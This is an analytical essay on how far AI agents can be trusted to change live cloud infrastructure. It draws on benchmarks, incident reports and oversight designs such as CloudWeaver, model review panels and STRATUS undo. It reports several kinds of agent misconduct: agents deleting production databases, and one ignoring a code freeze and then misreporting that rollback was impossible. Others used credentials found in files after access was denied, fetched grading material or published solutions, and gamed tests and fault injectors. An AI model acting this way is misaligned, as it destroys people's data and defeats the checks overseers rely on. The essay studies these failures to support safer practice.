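The percentage of schema errors depends on what the checks could detect, so it doesn't establish that schemas are the main difficulty in infrastructure work. Only 31 errors were classed as run-time problems, and 23 of those were references to missing files. None involved a full quota or a conflict with an existing database, which an emulator that starts empty is unlikely to produce.

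Nekrasov and colleagues also ran the benchmark's own reference solutions, and only 59 per cent passed Terraform's plan stage. They found that 117 of the 458 policies contained errors or were too strict, and repaired both the solutions and the policies before testing GPT-4o. Earlier scores on IaC-Eval, including a widely quoted 19 per cent for GPT-4, were therefore probably too low.

### Stronger models fail later

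Newer models do much better. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks and recorded the stage at which each answer failed:

| Result on the first attempt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 77 (41.4%) | 116 (62.4%) |
| Failed on syntax or schema | 76 | 28 |
| Failed to produce a plan | 15 | 14 |
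| Produced a plan that didn't meet the request | 18 | 28 |

Syntax and schema errors account for 70 per cent of GPT-4o's failures but only 40 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Jouini uses the term "failure promotion" for this shift, in which code that once failed an early check now passes it and fails a later one. The benchmark's last check is on the plan, and the code is never applied. If the pattern continues, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will appear only during or after an apply, where this kind of benchmark can't detect them.

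Access to information helped as much as a better model. GPT-4o solved 70.4 per cent of the tasks when it could look up the provider's documentation, and 84.4 per cent when it could also retry up to three times after an error. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* reports a similar gain for GPT-5, from 55 per cent with documentation to 74 per cent with a team of agents that check each other's work. When Jouini also showed GPT-4o the text of the policy, its score rose to 93.0 per cent and its policy failures fell from 14 to 3. Most of the original 14 had come from requirements the model hadn't seen. An agent has the same problem if it hasn't read the real state of an account, such as the 40 databases it already holds, and a better model won't fix that.

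*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven models on whether their code was valid, produced a successful plan and had secure settings. These results were partly independent, so a good score on one check was not enough to predict the others.

### Deployment to an empty account

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested code from six models, all now old, by deploying it to AWS. The 153 tasks used CloudFormation, partly because deleting a stack removes everything the test created. The models succeeded on between 20.8 and 30.2 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. Claude 3.5, the best of them, reached 95.5 per cent within 15 attempts when it received the error messages.

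Of the templates that passed the syntax checks, 42.7 per cent failed when AWS tried to create the resources. This is good evidence that checks without deployment miss many errors, at least in templates written by models of that period. But the account had default quotas and no existing resources, and the researchers emptied it after each run, so no template could delete four years of order records, overwrite an engineer's emergency fix or exceed a quota that other teams had nearly filled.

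An empty account also causes failures that a real account might not. The most common error, 14.7 per cent of the total, was a template with a blank parameter, often for a network or a login key. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models assumed these things already existed. The ticket shop already has both, and a new server there belongs in `shop-net`. A template that takes the network as a parameter is therefore closer to what the shop needs than one that creates another network, but only the template that creates a network would deploy in the benchmark.

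Many templates written by people also failed to deploy in the empty account. The researchers collected their tasks from AWS's samples and public repositories. Of the 465 templates that passed the syntax check, deployment testing eliminated 57 per cent, leaving 200. Comparing this result with the models' scores isn't fair, since some templates were out of date or depended on resources elsewhere. Still, a low first-attempt score in this setting doesn't show that a model is worse than an engineer.

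### Agents on running systems

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent benchmark, tests agents on running systems that already have problems. Agents had administrator rights and usually 30 minutes to complete each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a hung database node or correcting drift in a job scheduler. The systems ran in containers, on virtual machines or on physical servers.

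The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, three times per task. Anthropic's Fable 5, running in the company's Claude Code program, had the best average score, 89.2 per cent, and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same program averaged 52.6 per cent. Fable 5 solved ten of the 12 tasks perfectly at least once, but fell short in two of its 30 attempts at those tasks, so one successful rehearsal by an agent is weaker evidence than one successful run of a script.

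Because these systems had a history, the benchmark could measure what agents left behind. Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the service worked, 80.9 per cent of those on whether the repair would last (for example, through a restart), and only 38.9 per cent of those on clean-up. The clean-up figure comes from two tasks, and in one of them nearly every attempt left the incident marked as open, so it is a poor guide to clean-up in general.

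Some agents did damage while diagnosing the problem. In one task, a database's latest changes were in a separate log file, and opening the database could make the software clean up the log and discard data needed for the recovery. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt failed this way because the agent hadn't copied the log first. An approval rule that requires permission for changes but not for reading would not have prevented this.

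Gao and colleagues also used a language model to look for dangerous actions among 16,511 recorded commands. It flagged 27, but the review was incomplete, so the other commands were not necessarily safe. Three were destructive, including one that deleted a live database copy. Another 22 were attempts to find or read the benchmark's grading material, and one agent fetched the published solution, so some of the scores may be too high.

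InfraBench has no cloud provider in it yet, although the researchers plan to add managed cloud systems. The four settings can reveal different errors:

| Error | Tarasova and colleagues: template only | Nekrasov and colleagues: emulator | Zhang and colleagues: empty AWS account | Gao and colleagues: running test systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that doesn't exist | yes | yes | yes | rarely relevant |
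| Refusal by the provider | no | only if the emulator refuses too | yes | no provider |
| Quota that other teams have used up | no | no | no | no |
| Damage to existing data | no | no | no | yes |
| Drift | no | no | no | yes, where the testers created it |

### DataTalks.Club: a record restored at the wrong moment

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a learning community whose course website held two and a half years of students' work. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, as he said in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. On 26 February 2026 he lost the site's production database while working with Claude Code. His own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives this sequence:

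1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that managed the course site, although the agent advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had a new laptop, and Terraform's record of what existed was still on the old one. Without the record, Terraform started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it partway.
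3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the record, to the new laptop.
4. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old record, which described production, replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent couldn't finish deleting the duplicates one by one. It proposed `terraform destroy` instead, on the grounds that Terraform had created them. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the production network, servers and database.

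Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that explains only part of it. The missing record caused the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` reached production because the old record was restored after the decision to clean up and before the command ran. Had the record stayed missing, the command could have deleted only the duplicates. As in the DynamoDB outage, a judgement that was correct when made was out of date when the software acted on it.

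The infrastructure code had nothing wrong with it, so testing it would not have helped, but a preview would have. `terraform destroy` normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, and the production database would have been on the list. Grigorev's timeline mentions automatic approval, which skips the confirmation.

An ordinary restore drill the day before the deletion would probably have passed, because the automated snapshots still existed. They disappeared along with the database, and to discover this in a test, Grigorev would have had to delete a database and then look for its snapshots. AWS's support team found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he hadn't fully tested.

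### PocketOS: a token that could delete anything

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The database was on a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, which it decided to fix by deleting a volume. It searched for a way to do it, found an API token in an unrelated file and sent a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

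Reports disagree about whether PocketOS got all its data back. Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when he was relying on a three-month-old copy. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company later recovered the database and the customer has all its data. Railway also told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports the recovery but adds that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches Crane's situation before the recovery, so it probably came from his earlier post. A full recovery is more likely, although the assurance that nothing was missing comes from Railway.

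The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, but that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. This token gave access to everything in the account. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the loss.

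Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee publicly explained this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared 11 days before PocketOS's. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

Excessive permission is therefore a well-supported cause, but it is less certain that the agent confused staging with production. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But a model's explanation after the event may not describe what led to the command. Live Science doubts that the "confession" shows any understanding.

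No test of a planned change could have caught this, because the deletion wasn't part of one. Crane could have learned what the token could do by trying it on a throwaway volume, and a recovery drill that assumed the whole volume was gone would have shown that the newest copy stored elsewhere was three months old.

### Cases with thinner evidence

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises a July 2025 incident reported by the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. He said that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his application's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. The freeze was apparently an instruction that the agent could ignore, not a limit on its permissions.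 Trying the prohibited command on a scratch database during the freeze would have shown this.

*What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, reports that in July 2026 a developer gave an agent broad access to a live database and told it to run whatever commands it needed to fix problems with the site's structure and content. Ten minutes later, every table was empty. The account is second-hand and Secure.com has an interest in such stories, so the details may be unreliable. The clearest cause is the agent's broad access. Testing the same task on a copy of the database might have exposed the danger, but an agent can act differently from one run to the next.

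The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that an AWS service was disrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that this was user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The two accounts are compatible on what happened, but they differ on whether to blame the agent's choice or the permissions that allowed it, both of which were necessary for the disruption. A trial in a disposable environment would have been a poor test, because deleting and recreating such an environment is harmless.

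### Mistaking one environment for another

Kaya and colleagues also measured how often agents cause this kind of damage. They built an imaginary shop with production and staging data in nine kinds of database, then gave agents ordinary requests, such as clearing old test data out of staging, that contained an unmentioned hazard. The agents used six small models that can run on a local machine. With default settings, they permanently destroyed protected data in 0 to 15 per cent of trials, depending on the database. More than half of the losses involved only a backup copy, and one task was worded so that agents could easily think they should remove it.

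The clearest case of confusion was in Valkey, a database that keeps its data in numbered compartments. Every connection starts in compartment 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with a loss, the agent tried to empty staging with `FLUSHDB`, which empties the connection's current compartment. The agent hadn't switched compartments, so the command emptied production. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that their layout made this mistake easy.

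`FLUSHDB` clears whichever database it is connected to, so it would have been the right command on a different connection. Similarly, `terraform destroy` deletes whatever is in Terraform's state record, and the request that deleted PocketOS's volume identified it only by a long string of letters and digits. A reviewer reading such a command can't tell whether it will hit staging or production, and the command can pass every test in staging and still do damage in production.

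The experiment also reproduced something like the search for a token at PocketOS. The researchers cut the agents' permissions and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied a request. The number was low partly because few agents came across the password. Qwen3.5-9B encountered it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Larger models may behave differently, although the agent at PocketOS ran on one of the strongest models of its time.

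An agent can also be wrong about its environment because people have misinformed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Claude models acted on real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real.

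This also makes benchmark results harder to interpret. Agents that search for the grading material, as some did in InfraBench, are evidently responding to signs of a test. They may act differently on a system they believe is live, and an agent that mistakes a live system for a test may behave as it would in a test.

### No count of uneventful changes

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents between 2022 and 2026. It separates cases of real harm from researchers' demonstrations of what could go wrong, a distinction that many news reports blur. But no list of incidents can show how risky a change by an agent is, because that requires a second number:

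> risk per change = harmful changes ÷ all changes

Known incidents don't show how risky it is to let agents change infrastructure, because nobody publishes how many changes agents make in total. If agents had caused 50 serious deletions, the risk per change would be one in 2,000 if they had made 100,000 changes, but one in two million if they had made 100 million. A team might reasonably ban agents at the first rate and hardly worry at the second. The number of harmful changes is also uncertain, since companies have reasons not to disclose their own.

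Benchmarks don't supply the missing rate. Kaya and colleagues deliberately put hazards into their tasks, so a 15 per cent loss rate there doesn't mean that 15 per cent of routine changes would lose data. Similarly, Fable 5's 77.8 per cent isn't its success rate on a company's everyday work, which is probably easier than recovering a hung database node.

The incidents also don't show that agents are more dangerous than people. The deletions at Atlassian, at Azure DevOps and in Traugott and Brown's story were all human mistakes. A fair comparison would give engineers and agents the same tasks, permissions and time. The matched comparison by Barrak and colleagues comes closest, but it covered only wasteful patterns in code, not commands on live systems.

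Agents do act faster than people. Nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's volume. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of a company whose API had just carried out the deletion. Having time to intervene isn't always enough. Grigorev stopped his agent when it began to create too many resources, but about an hour later he let it run the deletion because its explanation sounded sensible.

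## How far an agent can be trusted with live infrastructure

Nobody knows how often agents damage the infrastructure they change, so the case for limiting them has to rest on an argument instead of a failure rate:

1. Trust in coding agents rests largely on tests that they can run and repeat before anything takes effect.
2. For infrastructure, such tests omit conditions that decide the outcome.
3. Some of the errors that tests miss affect many users or can't be undone.
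4. So trust in an agent that changes infrastructure must rest partly on something other than prior tests.

A team can accept this conclusion and still let an agent make most changes alone, as long as something else limits the damage from a bad change.

### How well the premises hold

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's work as a loop in which the agent revises a program until it passes an evaluator, usually a set of tests. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, under a set of assumptions about where the program will run.

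That supports the first premise as a description, but the tests are weaker support than they seem. In one of their examples, an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database, reported six times the throughput and passed every test because it had noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable and regenerated them instead of storing them. They also cite an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8 per cent of the patches marked correct failed the developers' own tests. People use coding agents anyway, partly because a bad release is usually easy to roll back.

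For the second premise, Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the assumed environment matches the real one. They call the difference between the two the model gap. A more detailed model would also have to be checked for accuracy, and the real world keeps changing. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. An engineer can check all 65,536 possible inputs to a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Testing that `receipts` refuses public access is closer to checking that circuit than to testing a route change in `shop-net`, so the premise is true of some infrastructure changes and nearly false of others.

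The second premise alone also doesn't distinguish infrastructure from application code, because application code has a model gap too. The third premise has to make that distinction, and the evidence for it is strong. Google's blank policy reached every region within seconds, and Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. But most infrastructure changes can't cause damage on that scale. The argument therefore applies only to changes that are both hard to test and capable of serious harm, and a rule for all infrastructure changes would be too broad.

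### People work under the same limits

Engineers can't reproduce production any more than agents can, yet companies give engineers access to it. If being unable to reproduce production rules out agents, it seems to rule out engineers as well.

Trust in engineers also rests on knowledge that nobody has written down. Krentsel and colleagues mention experience of earlier deployments, familiarity with the organisation and engineering common sense. An engineer at the ticket shop may know that a famous band's tickets go on sale on Friday, but an agent will have that information only if it appears in a source the agent checks. Engineers also earn trust by learning from incidents. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, reviewed systems that store an agent's experience for later use, and found no study in which a repeated incident took fewer resources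 to resolve.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop and ask, as people can. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine operations, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Across five combinations of model and agent program, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which it acted. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-object errors. Agents were barely more cautious when the wording placed the operation on a shared or production system.

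Only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit, so a team that writes careful instructions should expect much lower percentages. Ji and colleagues also didn't test engineers on the same instructions, and engineers presumably guess sometimes too. The weak response to danger is more worrying, because a sensible colleague would ask before doing something dangerous.

An engineer who deletes a database also has to face the people who needed it, but when an agent deletes one, whoever gave it access has to face them. Companies also limit what their engineers can access. A new employee rarely gets credentials on the first day that can delete every volume in the account, but the agent at PocketOS found such credentials in a file.

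Agents have been compared with people on database repairs. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident-Arena* that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the scenarios in a benchmark called DBA-Bench, while the best automated system managed 17.9 per cent. But the people were specialists in what was being tested, the tasks were repairs instead of planned changes, and the agents predate today's strongest models. In Fu and colleagues' own benchmark of 20 incidents on running applications, the best agent made a lasting repair without side effects in 64.3 per cent of attempts. They report no human score for that benchmark, so it's unclear how much of the gap between agents and people remains.

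Other comparisons mostly measure speed. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that agents following playbooks resolved well-understood network incidents about a hundred times faster than processes run by people. In *Diviner* (2026), the median time to mitigate an incident was about a third of the usual when engineers had an agent's help, although they may have used it on easier incidents. Neither result shows whether an agent alone causes less damage than engineers do. No one seems to have published an experiment in which engineers and agents applied the same infrastructure changes to the same live cloud account.

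### Errors of reasoning and missing information

A better model makes fewer reasoning errors, and there is room for improvement. Fu and colleagues cite a study, R2Act, in which 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid recovery action. But better reasoning can't replace facts the model has no access to. Zhao and colleagues report that agents with tools often beat assistants that only search documents because they obtain more evidence, not because they reason better about the same evidence.

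Much of the missing evidence is available to an agent that can read the live account:

| Possible error at the ticket shop | Would better reasoning prevent it? | Would reading live state prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting `orders-db` replaces it with an empty database | yes, the documentation covers it | yes, the preview lists the replacement |
| The account already holds 40 databases | no | yes |
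| Someone raised the memory to 16 GB for a reason | no | only the change, not the reason |
| Another agent is about to delete the same server | no | not before it happens |
| Deleting four years of receipts takes longer than the script allows | partly, by allowing for a delay | no, only the amount of data is visible |

The result of an infrastructure change depends on the code, the recorded state, the real state, provider behaviour, quotas and time. An agent with good read access can learn the recorded state, the real state and most quotas, which is a big improvement on testing in an empty account. But it still has to predict the result without running the change in production, and it has little information about provider behaviour and timing.

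An agent also has to act on the information it has. The Claude models that reached real systems during security tests had evidence that the systems were real but discounted it. This is a reasoning error that better models may well make less often.

### Agents make testing cheaper

An agent can wait 22 minutes for a test cycle at no salary cost. It can also build a fresh copy of the shop for every change, restore a backup every week and write the tests that people never get around to. Catching the error behind Cloudflare's February outage required a test with two prefixes, and agents are good at writing such tests. So agents should reduce the number of errors that get through because nobody took the time to test for them.

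Cheap repetition has a drawback, however. Suppose each attempt at a change is right with probability *q*, and a wrong attempt passes the tests with probability *e*. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the share of accepted changes that are wrong is

> (1 − q)e / (q + (1 − q)e)

With *e* at 10 per cent, about 9 per cent of accepted changes are wrong on an easy task (*q* = 0.5) and 66 per cent on a hard one (*q* = 0.05). An engineer who tried the hard task once would usually fail the test and look for help, but an agent with unlimited attempts nearly always produces a change that passes. The formula also understates the share of wrong changes, because an agent reads the error messages and fits its next attempt to the test. It helps to keep some tests back from the agent for a final check, as Krentsel and colleagues recommend.

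Adding reviewers doesn't close the model gap either. If ten agents review a change using the same staging results, all ten can miss what staging leaves out.

### Practice in a simulator

Better simulators would let agents make mistakes without harming live infrastructure, but an agent trained on an emulator also learns the emulator's errors. Li and colleagues suggest training on the real cloud instead, with many agents sharing the same accounts and each seeing only its own resources. This would preserve the provider's real behaviour and save setup time, but it is so far a proposal with no results.

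*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs cloud services. On one benchmark, restarting the failed parts made the injected faults disappear, because the program that injected them didn't recognise the restarted parts. The system exploited this in eight of the 18 problems. Restarting wouldn't fix a wrong setting in a real system, because the setting would still be there afterwards.

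Agents may also behave differently in real use than in tests. Fu and colleagues cite a study of how well models distinguish the two, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simulators are probably worth building for the ordinary errors they remove, but as with other tests, success in one doesn't guarantee success on live infrastructure.

### CloudWeaver: two agents and one virtual machine

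Some failures need no mistake by any agent. In Li and colleagues' example, agent A wants to delete a virtual machine for good. Agent B wants to replace the same machine, by deleting it and creating a new one. The result depends on whose request arrives first:

- If B deletes the machine first, A's request fails because the machine is gone. B creates the replacement. A is still retrying, and deletes it.
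- If A deletes the machine first, B's request fails. B sees that the machine is gone and creates a new one, so the machine that A meant to remove is back.

Each agent would pass any test run alone. The error messages don't help, because they give no hint that another agent wants something different.

Li and colleagues think the system should handle this, and that expecting agents to infer each other's plans only adds uncertainty. Their prototype, CloudWeaver, sits between the agents and the provider. It keeps a graph of all resources and their dependencies, and shows each agent the relevant part. Before forwarding a request, it determines what the request would affect and takes two kinds of precaution.

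The first is a lock. To create a server in `shop-net`, CloudWeaver takes an exclusive lock on the new server and a weaker "intention" lock on the network. Two agents can hold intention locks on the same network, so both can add servers. Deleting the network requires an exclusive lock on it, which CloudWeaver refuses while anyone is building in it.

The second is a capacity reservation. Say the account has 39 databases and a limit of 40, and two agents each try to create one. Both check the quota and find room. CloudWeaver would reserve the last place for the first agent and delay or reject the second agent's request before it reaches the provider. This fixes the weakness of the check n + c ≤ q, whose result can go out of date before the apply.

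A blocked agent gets a report that identifies the conflicting resource and the other agent's purpose, so it can change its plan instead of retrying, but somebody still has to decide whether a given machine should exist.

The evaluation is thin. It consists of the six Azure operations described earlier and a mathematical check of the locking protocol, including a proof that it can't deadlock. The operations didn't include the case of the two agents with one machine, or a quota running out. Each lock seems to cover a single operation, so A's request could still arrive between B's deletion and B's replacement. CloudWeaver also needs rules for what each provider's operations affect, and the authors leave generating those automatically to future work. CloudWeaver wouldn't stop a lone agent with permission to delete `orders-db`, since nothing conflicts with the request.

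### Semantic Quorum Assurance: a panel of models

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, deal with that lone agent. In their example, an agent investigates a database timeout, wrongly blames the firewall and proposes opening the database to the whole internet. The code is valid and the agent may edit firewall rules, so ordinary checks let the change through. Their design adds a panel:

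1. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a signed record of what it read and did.
2. The system scores the possible consequences and picks a panel of two, four or seven models. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as database administrator or backup reviewer. They can't change anything.
3. Each model votes, with a confidence adjusted for its past accuracy. A riskier change needs more support, and a confident rejection from a critical role blocks it.
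4. A separate gate, which alone has write access, checks the votes and makes the change.

The score of a change starts from a base value and rises with uncertainty:

> base = max(B × P, γI, λD)
>
> R = 1 − (1 − base)(1 − ηU)

*B* is the blast radius, *P* the level of privilege the change needs, *I* its irreversibility, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *U* the uncertainty of the evidence, each scored from 0 to 1. The other letters are weights. Taking the maximum is a good choice because an average would let a tiny blast radius offset a permanent deletion.

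He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented changes built from templates. On the changes held back for testing, a single agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe ones, while the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The median delay ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. A panel of copies of one small model approved 21.0 per cent, so the benefit came from diversity, not the number of votes. In a simulation where the panel members always made the same errors, the full design approved 8.4 per cent.

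I'd treat the 0.3 per cent with caution because it comes from only 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times. If the five runs tend to agree, even a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about 2.5 per cent by the 3/n rule. More importantly, the panel received a snapshot of the state that showed the hazard, for example that a volume held the only usable backup, so the experiment measured errors of reasoning. He and Yu also wrote 40 ambiguous scenarios in which vital information was missing, where an infrastructure test helps least, but left them out of the main results.

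They didn't measure human review either, and assumed a median wait of 12 minutes. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who approves that often is likely to miss the rare one that doesn't.

### STRATUS: only steps that can be taken back

A different approach is to let the agent be wrong and make sure it can go back. STRATUS has agents that detect and diagnose a failure, which may only read, and one that tries to repair it. The system measures how bad things are as a weighted sum:

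> severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The system records the current state before each repair attempt. The repairing agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them in order, and the repairing agent can try something else. In one example, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

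STRATUS rejects any command that has no matching undo, or converts it into one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Using GPT-4o, an old model by now, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo failed repairs and try again. It solved only 3 when it could retry but not undo, because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt, and 2 when it had one attempt per problem. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that undo makes agents more capable as well as safer.

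The guarantee that severity never rises assumes that nobody else changes the system during an attempt and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. A shared cloud account doesn't meet either assumption, and Chen and colleagues admit that exact restoration is hard for application data and outside systems. If customers of the ticket shop place 50 orders during an attempt, restoring the earlier database exactly would delete them. The guarantee also doesn't cover severity during the attempt, when customers may already be suffering. The severity measure misses damage that triggers no alert, such as the deletion of the shop's only backup, so preventing that deletion depends entirely on the filter recognising the command as destructive.

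*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) goes further and limits agents to seven recovery actions, each of which a small trusted program checks before running it. An agent can still pick the wrong action, but it can't request a dangerous one that isn't on the list. Limits in the system may matter more here than a better interface. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents configuring networks, a higher-level interface made agents more reliable but didn't change the rate of collateral damage. The separation between customers' networks kept one customer's mistakes from affecting another. This evidence is tentative because the pilot had at most 20 runs per setting.

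The undo approach seems the best supported of the four for changes that can be undone. For other changes it can only refuse, which is often right. None of these designs has been shown to work on a live system. Of the 22 systems based on language models that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two are allowed to make changes. One of those two, STRATUS, has only benchmark results, and the evidence for the other is a study with 20 engineers. The only controlled production result in their survey is for Narya, an older system that chooses from a narrow set of preventive actions. Its developers measured it for 15 months. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain wider authority through many narrow permissions, each with its own evidence, and I think the results so far support that view.

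### Five changes to the ticket shop

A team can set those permissions by grading each kind of change on how much of the system it can affect, how easily it can be undone, and how much can be learned from testing it first. The grades here are judgements, and another team could reasonably grade a change higher or lower.

| Change | Reach | Way back | What a test can settle | What the agent may do |
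|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a cost label to `receipts` | almost none | remove the label | nearly everything | apply it alone |
| Change the log settings on the servers | all servers, but one group at a time | restore the old settings | errors at the start, not slow ones | apply it alone, in stages a day or more apart |
| Change a route in `shop-net` | the whole shop at once | restore the old route | whether the route is valid, not how live traffic behaves | apply it after a person approves the plan |
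| Encrypt `orders-db` | the whole shop | a fresh manual snapshot, or none | whether the restore works, not the final switch | prepare and rehearse it, for a person to apply |
| Delete an old encryption key | unknown | cancel within 7 to 30 days, then none | almost nothing | search the logs and report |

An agent can safely edit labels, because a wrong label does no harm and the task requires no other permission. The exception would be a clean-up script that uses labels to choose what to delete, so someone should check once for such a script.

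Rolling out the log settings in stages a day or more apart would expose a slowly filling disk on a few servers before the change reached the rest, and the agent can wait between stages.

An agent may need to change a network route that can't be rolled out in stages. If the new route is wrong, it may also cut off the agent, which then can't restore the old one. A timer outside the network would limit the outage to a few minutes by restoring the old route unless someone confirms the new one. With the timer in place and the change scheduled for a quiet hour, some teams would no longer require approval beforehand.

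For the encryption, the agent can take the snapshot, encrypt a copy and rehearse the restore in a test account. A person should make the final switch, because orders placed after the snapshot are lost unless the shop stops selling first, and how long to stop is a business decision. The old database should also have a deletion lock that the agent has no permission to remove.

The key is the hardest case, even though deleting it takes one command. An agent can search old logs for uses of the key for longer than a person would, but finding none is weak evidence that nobody needs it. Keeping the key has little downside, so it may be best if neither an agent nor a person deletes it.

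He and Yu's score would treat uncertainty differently. With η at 0.5, a harmless change with no supporting evidence scores 0.5, the same as a well-documented change with a base value of 0.5. That is too strict for the label, because poor testability matters in proportion to the harm a mistake could do. It should count for little in the first row and a great deal in the last.

Grades can change as a record builds up. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes playbooks that start under supervision and run alone after enough successes. That works for log settings, which the shop may change every week, but it can't work for encrypting `orders-db`, which the shop will do only once. For rare changes like that, adding a snapshot, a lock or a delay helps a team more than waiting for the agent to build a record.
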